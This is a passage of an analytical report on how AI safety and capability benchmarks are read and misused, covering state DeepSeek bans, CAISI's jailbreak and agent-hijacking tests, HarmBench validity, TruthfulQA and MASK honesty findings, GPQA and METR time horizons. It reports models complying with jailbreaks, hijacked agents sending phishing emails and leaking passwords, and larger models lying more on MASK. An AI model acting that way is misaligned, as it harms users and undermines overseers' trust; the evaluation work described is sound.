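- Texas acted first. AP's *Texas governor orders ban on DeepSeek, RedNote for government devices* quotes Governor Greg Abbott's warning about "data-harvesting AI".
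- Virginia followed on 11 February 2025. In the Virginia governor's office's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025), Youngkin spoke of protecting information from the Chinese Communist Party.
- Tennessee cited data privacy and cyber security in March, according to the Tennessee governor's office's *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025).
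- North Dakota carried out a risk assessment. Its IT department, NDIT (2025), listed the collection of personal information, storage in China and sharing with third parties, and mentioned a leak of more than a million records.
- Alabama's governor cited DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese government and its capacity to collect data, as the National Law Review reports.

Oklahoma came closest to citing Cisco. When it announced a ban on 21 March, the Oklahoma governor's office (2025) wrote that R1 had "demonstrated a high vulnerability to adversarial manipulation", which allowed people to bypass its safety measures and generate harmful content. That fits Cisco's result, but the office named no test and gave no percentage. It could equally have meant other work, since Futurism reports that the security company Adversa AI had also found R1 very easy to jailbreak. GovTech reports that DeepSeek's storage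 of chats and files in China also violated the state's data standard, which would probably have been enough reason for a ban on its own.

The Louisiana governor's office cited findings by the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek spread covert propaganda and transferred Americans' data to China. The committee had also accused DeepSeek of using stolen American technology and restricted chips.

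No public statement clearly ties any of these bans to the 100% attack success rate Cisco reported. Oklahoma's officials may have relied on it, but the timing of the other states' bans looks coincidental. Misusing a benchmark requires relying on its score, so on this evidence the bans do not count as misuse.

### The US government's own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI published its first study of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks.

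The most secure DeepSeek model was R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Under a common jailbreaking technique, it responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from the user's task. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over users' passwords.

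The jailbreak result supports Cisco's finding that R1 was easy to break. The hijacking result is more relevant to a ban on official devices, because the victim is the person using the model. But NIST's summary gives only the ratio, not the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, which would justify very different responses.

Politicians cited this study publicly. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one Chinese company's models, so its results cannot support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. According to MeriTalk, CAISI called the results preliminary. In Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped the study would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal government devices.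 The hijacking tests gave him some relevant evidence. His comment shows that benchmark results were used to argue for a restriction, but not that Congress would have acted differently without them.

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with their refusals removed, called CAISI's study a political attack. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected that outsiders cannot reproduce private benchmarks, that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it blurred the difference between DeepSeek's online service and a copy of the model running on the user's own computer.

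His last objection is the strongest, because a local copy need not send anything to China and so does not raise concerns about data in the same way. The complaint about open models is only partly fair, because CAISI included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But NIST's summary combines the American models into one jailbreak figure, so a reader cannot see how gpt-oss did. Llama's 96% in Cisco's test suggests that the comparison Hartford wanted could have made DeepSeek look less unusual. The leak of SWE-bench Verified's answers shows why CAISI might want private benchmarks.

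CAISI's defenders value its public warnings. In June 2026, after reports that the government had told the centre to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let it keep publishing. He argued that its work on DeepSeek's security flaws helps developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Budd, 2026). Two months later, Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content (Khanna, 2026).

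Not all later evaluations cover safety. CAISI's (2026) study of DeepSeek V4 Pro reported only ability and cost. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas the 2025 study had found DeepSeek more expensive. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, covers V4 Pro's resistance to jailbreaks. It reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and that a jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

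CAISI has since improved its jailbreak tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of another Chinese open-weight model, it wrote 30 private requests for help with cyberattacks. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used whichever worked best. It then measured both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail its answers contained. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, which counting refusals alone would not have shown.

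GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests. But when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in developing software exploits, with no malicious purpose stated, it refused none. A model can therefore score well on HarmBench-style requests and still do the same kind of work when it is described neutrally. CAISI also warned that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so jailbreak tests give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

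### Does HarmBench measure one tendency to refuse?

A single score is easiest to interpret if one property produces it. For HarmBench, the obvious candidate is a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tests for such a tendency using a construct validity framework from psychology and data from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five safety benchmarks into one number.

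Four of the five benchmarks appeared to target refusal of harmful requests. On three of those, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, so they differed too little to analyse. On HarmBench they passed 67%. Stewart and colleagues used the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Two judge models scored the responses, and a response passed only when both gave it full marks.

The simplest version of their analysis gives each model *i* one number, θᵢ, for its tendency to refuse. Each item *j* has a difficulty *b*ⱼ and a number *a*ⱼ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a pass is then

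P(pass) = σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If one tendency lies behind the scores, this formula should predict results about as well as one that gives each model several numbers. The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version to the rest, and compared its predictions with what they had hidden. They repeated this with five different random splits.

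The version with separate tendencies for direct, contextual and copyright requests did better every time. Its average prediction error (log-loss) was 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best version with one tendency. Roughly speaking, the probability assigned to the result that occurred rose from 72% to 77%. Using HarmBench's seven subject categories instead reduced the error only slightly more, to 0.255. The evidence therefore rules out a single tendency but doesn't establish how many there are.

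The copyright tendency was the most distinct. The tendencies for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright items, two tendencies still predicted better than one, but by a smaller margin (0.278 against 0.293).

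Models with equal scores can pose very different risks. One model might refuse everything except the 100 copyright requests, while another refuses everything except 100 requests that include all 56 on chemical and biological harm. Both would score 75%, but a government would have far more reason to worry about the second.

Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. The two companies' models differed on 13 items when matched by their overall tendency to refuse, but on only one when matched separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests. Some apparent differences between companies may therefore come from mixing several kinds of request in one score. They do not rule out real differences, because the groups were small and models from the same company resemble each other.

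The audit barely weakens Cisco's result for R1. R1 failed every request in the sample, so its failure rate was the same for every kind of request. The problem the audit found affects intermediate scores, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36% and o1's 26%, which don't show which kinds of attack succeeded. The audit also used HELM's judges rather than HarmBench's classifier, so its findings may not fully apply to other ways of scoring the same requests.

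In HELM's data, weak refusal was common among open-weight models from many developers, not only DeepSeek. Open-weight models passed 50.7% of HarmBench items on average, compared with 77.6% for models that users can reach only through a company's service.

### Changing the scorer

Cisco replaced HarmBench's scoring, and a change of scorer can change the result. The best available estimate of how much comes from an experiment in which Khan and Hadfield-Menell recombined five safety benchmarks. HarmBench was not among the five, but they contain the same kind of harmful request.

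When the researchers kept the requests fixed and changed the scorer, the share of answers rated unsafe varied with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. When they kept the scorer fixed and changed the requests, the figure was 9.9 points. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. Scorers with strict, explicit rules gave more consistent results. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, varied by 5.6 points across sets of requests, compared with 14.2 for StrongREJECT's, which also rates how convincing an answer is.

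Rankings were stable at the extremes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest), excluding one scorer that rated nearly everything unsafe. Google's Gemma 2 always came between 11th and 13th, and two models that someone had deliberately altered to stop them refusing requests always came between 1st and 4th. The ranks of the seven models in the middle varied much more, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places. The three whose ranks varied most were versions that developers had adapted for finance or medicine, the kind of model a bank or hospital might be choosing between.

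Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For each type, the researchers calculated how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models. They compared this with how similarly a single benchmark ranked the models on that type and on its other types. If the benchmarks measure the harms they name, different benchmarks' rankings for the same harm should be more similar than one benchmark's rankings for different harms.

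| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Benchmark results mostly agree on which models help with fraud, but not on which ones endanger privacy. Many of the disputed answers explained a harmful practice without giving instructions, or discussed a hypothetical case. Some scorers count any explanation of a harmful practice as unsafe, while others count only answers that include usable steps.

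## TruthfulQA and GPQA: research question sets read as measures of honesty and reasoning

TruthfulQA and GPQA largely avoid the disagreements scorers can have about whether an answer to a HarmBench-style request is harmful, because their makers settled in advance which answers are right. People disagree instead about what a high score shows. Researchers wrote TruthfulQA to find out whether language models repeat common misconceptions, but critics say developers treat tests like it as evidence of honesty. GPQA's makers wanted difficult questions for experiments on supervising AI, and companies cite its scores when they advertise their models' reasoning.

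### Questions that invite a false answer

Language models learn by predicting text written by people, so they can pick up popular mistakes along with facts. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training text makes likely. They asked four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but unhelpful, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

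Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA's 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and removed those it reliably got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write the other 380. Because they sought questions that models were likely to get wrong, a model's score does not estimate how often the model misleads ordinary users.

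In the main version of the test, the model writes a one-sentence answer and a person judges it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured whether answers were informative. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%.

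Larger models generally did worse on TruthfulQA. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. To check whether the phrasing of the questions caused this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each to produce ordinary trivia questions. Larger models did better on those, which suggests that they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

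The TruthfulQA paper says that a model that scores well might not be equally truthful on other tasks, and notes that the test leaves out long articles and extended conversations. It says a poor score is more informative, because it shows that the model's truthfulness is not robust.

### Truthfulness reported as honesty

TruthfulQA tests whether a model's answers are true, but not whether the model is honest. MASK measures honesty by checking a model's statements against its beliefs. A model that would lie for its operator can get every TruthfulQA question right, because nothing in the test gives it a reason to lie.

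In the MASK paper, Ren and colleagues write that developers "often mistakenly interpret truthfulness benchmarks as honesty evaluations". They cite one company document in support, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. They quote it as saying that Anthropic's honesty tests checked whether models were "providing accurate and factual information", but the quoted words do not mention TruthfulQA.

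Anthropic took a similar approach with its next model, again using other tests. Under the heading "Honesty evaluations", the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* reports how well the model recalled facts, using 150 of Anthropic's own questions, and how accurately it answered questions about long documents. The factual test measured some honesty, because Anthropic scored an admission of uncertainty differently from a wrong answer. Claude 2.1 was more likely than Claude 2.0 to decline to answer when it might have been wrong. But the document test mostly measured reading comprehension, and neither test gave the model a reason to say something it knew to be false.

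There is good evidence that one leading developer counted accuracy as honesty, but much weaker evidence that the practice was common or that anyone released a model because of a TruthfulQA score.

Accuracy can rise while honesty falls. Ren and colleagues compared both with the computing power used to train 27 models, using a rank correlation, which runs from −100% when two rankings are exact opposites to 100% when they are identical. Computing power correlated with accuracy at 87.3% and with honesty on MASK at −59.9%. Models trained with more computing power tended to lie more, but using accuracy as a measure of honesty would have made them look more honest.

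More recently, Anthropic has tested honesty much more directly. It ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying and flattery. The result still depends on how well the reviewing model recognises deception.

### Scores that rise with general ability

Before he led the work on MASK, Richard Ren had studied how far safety benchmarks measure general ability under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word in their title for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Their method had three steps:

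1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

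They reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer. The results varied widely:

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 77.7% |
| HarmBench, with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing under attack | −31.4% |
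| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP-Bio | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

TruthfulQA's figure is very high. For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%, and the average correlation between the capability benchmarks was only 67.5%.

With a correlation this strong, a rising score may reflect only greater knowledge. Suppose a model answers correctly only when it knows the fact and states it. If it knows the facts behind 60% of the questions and states what it knows 90% of the time, it scores 54%. If its developer then trains it on more text and it knows 80% of the facts, it scores 72%, although it is no more honest than before.

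Knowledge can also enter through the scoring formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often check this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a lower score is better. If a model states confidence *c* in a group of answers and a share *p* of them is right, its score is

(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

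Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the lower, better score. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%. A measure built from the first term alone correlated at only 20.1%, so choosing the metric carefully can remove much of the problem.

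Warnings from a benchmark's makers are less effective. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that give enough information to determine the answer. Its makers presented these as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on the unambiguous questions correlate with capability at 76.8%. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on these questions as a safety metric.

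### Why a correlated test can still be useful

A property that improves as models become more capable can still matter for safety. For example, users are safer when a chatbot stops repeating the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, even if it stops only because it is better informed.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by TruthfulQA's makers on the forum LessWrong, replies to the criticism. It argues that a good score takes both knowledge and a "truthful orientation". If every company had already trained its models to be truthful, most of the remaining differences in score would come from knowledge. The test would then look like a measure of capability even if developers had used it, or questions like it, to make their models more truthful.

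The makers also have some evidence that training for truthfulness works. Base models, which have not yet been trained as chatbots, score well below chat models on TruthfulQA even when the two have similar results on capability benchmarks. This comparison holds knowledge roughly constant, so it is better evidence of a change in truthfulness than rising scores across model generations.

Ren and colleagues do not deny that such properties matter, but they expect more capable models to improve on them anyway and want safety researchers to work on problems that will persist. They also want companies to claim progress on safety only when safety has improved by more than capability gains alone would explain.

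Which argument matters more depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know whether the chatbot repeats medical myths, but has less reason to care why it avoids them. A regulator asking whether a company has made its models more honest needs evidence that separates honesty from knowledge, which a rising TruthfulQA score does not provide.

The relationship between benchmark scores and capability can also reverse. Larger models did worse on TruthfulQA in 2021, but by January 2025 its makers were reporting that the highest scorers were often the most capable models. Even base models seemed to improve with size. Anyone relying on a benchmark to be independent of capability therefore has to keep checking that it still is as models change.

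### Picking the true answer without the question

A model can also gain marks from the way the answers are written. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version offers one true answer and several false ones. TruthfulQA originally measured the probability a model assigned to each answer separately, but later testers often showed the model all the options at once, which let it compare them. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing and only one option can be correct, so a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song.

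In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. TruthfulQA's makers responded in January 2025 with a version that has one true and one false option per question, and recommended it over the original.

TruthfulQA's makers considered past results "likely valid" because nearly all models scored higher with two options. They reasoned that if models had been exploiting the extra options, capable ones should have scored higher on the old version. But guessing also works better with fewer options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. If it used a trick to narrow the five options to three, it would score about 73%, still below 80%. The makers' comparison could therefore miss a moderate amount of exploitation.

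The new version also has patterns in its answer options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on those options without the questions, and it picked the true answer 83% of the time.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler program that classifies answers using six superficial features, such as length and the number of negations. It correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where guessing would get 50%. Negations were the most useful clue. According to the project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This is partly unavoidable in a test about misconceptions, since the true answer is often "No".

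The program's accuracy was higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on one public leaderboard in September 2026. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models had to answer questions and the program did not. The program also learned from labelled TruthfulQA answers, whereas the test is meant for models that have not practised on it. These experiments show that a model could exploit the patterns, but not that any particular model did.

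Namjoo and colleagues removed the answer pairs whose patterns most clearly revealed the correct answer. This left 476 of 790 pairs, on which their program's accuracy fell to 52.2%. Fourteen open-weight models ranked in nearly the same order on the full and reduced sets, with a correlation of 91.5%. This suggests that the patterns had not badly distorted comparisons between models, although some agreement is automatic because the smaller set is part of the larger one.

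### GPQA as material for supervision experiments

As AI systems improve, their supervisors will face more answers that they cannot check for themselves, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) was a response to this problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues quote its makers as writing that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

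Specialists wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent more than half an hour on average with unrestricted access to the web.

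The gap between expert and non-expert accuracy makes GPQA's questions useful for research on supervising AI. A researcher can give a non-expert a question and an AI adviser, then test whether a method of supervision helps the person reach the right answer. The main result is the person's accuracy, with the AI's own score as background information.

Ren and colleagues call GPQA a capability benchmark. This fairly describes what an unaided model's score measures, but it is not an objection to the experiments GPQA's creators had in mind. More seriously, Ren and colleagues argue that much of the later research on scalable oversight has become an effort to make models answer questions more accurately, which is ordinary capability research.

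### From science questions to graduate-level reasoning

Companies report the unaided GPQA score. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) announced "a new standard on measures of reasoning, math, and coding" and listed GPQA first among its results. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, which covers the next version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes GPQA as a test of "graduate level science knowledge", which is closer to what it measures.

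Testers often use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen because both expert checkers answered them correctly and most non-experts got them wrong. A model that scores 70% on Diamond has therefore not necessarily beaten the human experts, whose 65% comes from the full set.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University, offer a three-step test for claims based on benchmarks. One of their examples is Anthropic's claim that Claude shows "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". Applied to a GPQA score, the test goes as follows:

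1. **What is claimed?** The claim concerns reasoning, a construct that nobody can measure directly. Accuracy at arithmetic, by contrast, is something a tester can simply count.
2. **What was measured?** The tester counted how often the model chose the correct one of four options on questions from three sciences.
3. **Do they match?** They match only if there is further evidence. The developer would have to show that the questions cover different kinds of reasoning and that scores agree with established tests. It would also need evidence that the ability extends beyond science, for example to logical puzzles.

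Salaudeen and colleagues compare this claim with two narrower ones. They describe their ratings as subjective.

| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Their judgement | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly supported | Clear guidance on interpreting the score |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Needs more evidence | Fields such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
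| It has general graduate-level reasoning ability | Largely unsupported | Other kinds of reasoning, and comparison with real graduate exams |

The answer format alone substantially affects GPQA scores. Chandak and colleagues selected 126 GPQA Diamond questions that human reviewers considered answerable without the options. When models had to write their own answers, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested in 2025 scored 60%. The options can help even a model that tries to solve the problem, since they found that models typically worked out an answer first, then tried again or weighed each option if theirs was not listed. A scientist who brings a new problem to a chatbot usually has no list of possible answers to give it.

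GPQA questions probably require reasoning, since searching the web helped non-experts so little, but they also require specialised knowledge, and a single score cannot separate the two. The Stanford verdict concerns only the evidence that GPQA provides. A model may reason at a graduate level even though GPQA cannot establish it, and a developer can use other tests to show that it does.

Salaudeen and colleagues write that governments and companies are already making high-stakes decisions based on questionable interpretations of benchmarks. They point to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which they say uses benchmark performance to classify risk, and to American policymakers' growing interest in evaluations. But they trace no specific policy decision to a claim about GPQA. Without that link, an inflated claim about reasoning misinterprets the score but is not a documented misuse of the benchmark.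 The claim may still have influenced officials or investors who left no record of their reasons.

The brief also proposes a rule that would make this influence easier to trace. Before deploying a system in a critical field such as healthcare, a developer would have to state which claims its tests support and why the tests are valid evidence for them. A hospital could then compare the developer's stated claims with the job it wants the system to do.

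## METR's time horizon: a trend measure used for forecasts and risk decisions

METR, the organisation that asked maintainers to review AI-written patches, wanted a measure with more practical meaning than a benchmark score. A manager can't tell from a score of 80% on GPQA, for example, how much work a model could take over. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its graph of rising horizons has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI could automate AI research, and METR draws on horizons when it assesses whether a new model could escape human control.

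### Timing people and fitting a curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length. An AI agent then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

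METR then fits a curve to the results. For a task of length *t*, it models the agent's chance of success as

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

where σ again gives a probability, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and *β* is 1. The formula simplifies to *h* / (*h* + *t*), which gives these chances of success:

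- On a one-hour task, 4/5 or 80%
- On a four-hour task, 4/8 or 50%
- On a 16-hour task, 4/20 or 20%

This model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap is often wider in practice. In an analysis dated 20 March, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour.

An average success rate of 50% can also hide large differences between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

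The original set had about 170 tasks. On 29 January, METR (2026) replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that last eight hours or more, up from 14. It has 157 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and security problems, along with 66 very short software tasks and five long machine learning projects from RE-Bench. METR updated its results again on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can complete tasks about as long as a working week.

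| Model | Date of METR's result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The rows come from different versions of the task set, so small differences between them mean little, but the trend is very steep. Kwa and colleagues found that the leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using the January task set, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

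### What METR says the number means

METR has been unusually open about how people misread its chart. In a note of 22 January, METR (2026) published a list of clarifications by one of the paper's main authors, who thought that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. The note and METR's results page answer several tempting readings of, say, an eight-hour horizon:

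| Reading | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| The model can work unattended for eight hours. | The horizon measures how hard a task is. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. |
| People can hand over any task shorter than eight hours. | Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. |
| The model can do a day of an experienced employee's work. | The comparison is with a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project. |
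| The model can automate all jobs. | The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and security, with clear instructions and automatic marking. |
| The model is better than one with a seven-hour horizon. | The error bars are far too wide to tell. |

The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to one note, it was unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

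Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. Task length is sometimes a poor guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs, models' success did not correlate with a job's price, which should roughly track an engineer's hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

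METR's author does stand by the trend. The January note calls the long-run slope, and the date at which it reaches tasks of one working month, the most important numbers in the paper. There is a good statistical reason to trust the slope more than any one horizon. If a model's horizon grows from *h*₁ to *h*₂ over a period *T*, the doubling time is

*T* × log 2 / log(*h*₂/*h*₁)

If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, both horizons would be twice as long, but their ratio and the doubling time would stay the same. If the percentage error grew with task length, the ratio and doubling time would be wrong too, and METR acknowledges that it lacks human times for most of its longer tasks.

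An independent re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this distinction. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by at most 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

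### When models outgrew the tasks

A time horizon is easiest to measure when the test includes many tasks that are too long for the model. Once the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate has to come from the fitted curve. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged January task set as nearly saturated.

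METR's March analysis shows how much Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours depended on details:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate.
- Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success cut the horizon to nine hours, although this would have been a better performance.
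- Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve gave answers that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

The second result follows from the shape of the curve, though it seems absurd. A steep logistic curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task. When the model does fail a few, the fitted curve flattens and crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR had also found a mistake in its fitting method, and correcting it on 3 March shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

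On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR was right not to invent a more precise number for models beyond the range of the test. But the warning meant that the chart could no longer rank the strongest models just as interest in them was growing.

METR's November update adds much longer tasks, which extends the measure's range but makes it less accurate. Few people can spend weeks on a test problem, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In March, METR calculated that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of a task's true length. If that also holds for the new tasks, one that METR lists at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160. The highest estimates are also the most likely to be too high, which would make the longest horizons too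 long. But METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, and ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

The update also includes tasks that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. These tasks are closer to a researcher's daily work, but there are still too few of them to show a trend.

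### Forecasts of automated research

The most modest forecasts use past horizons to predict future ones. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reviews her January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The best horizon was then about five hours, and she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. This is a supported use because she relied on the trend and stated the uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, roughly 40 hours, is near the top of her range, though METR measured it on different tasks.

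Extending the line further is simple arithmetic. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from 40 hours is

log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.1

At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach a one-month horizon in about seven and a half months, around the middle of 2027. At the older rate of seven months, it would take a little over 14 months, until early 2028. Both dates are well before 2030, when METR's original trend line would have reached the same point.

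However, these dates are for reaching a result on METR's test. Kwa and colleagues concluded that, "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks", AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Forecasters who omit that condition are making a stronger claim than Kwa and colleagues did.

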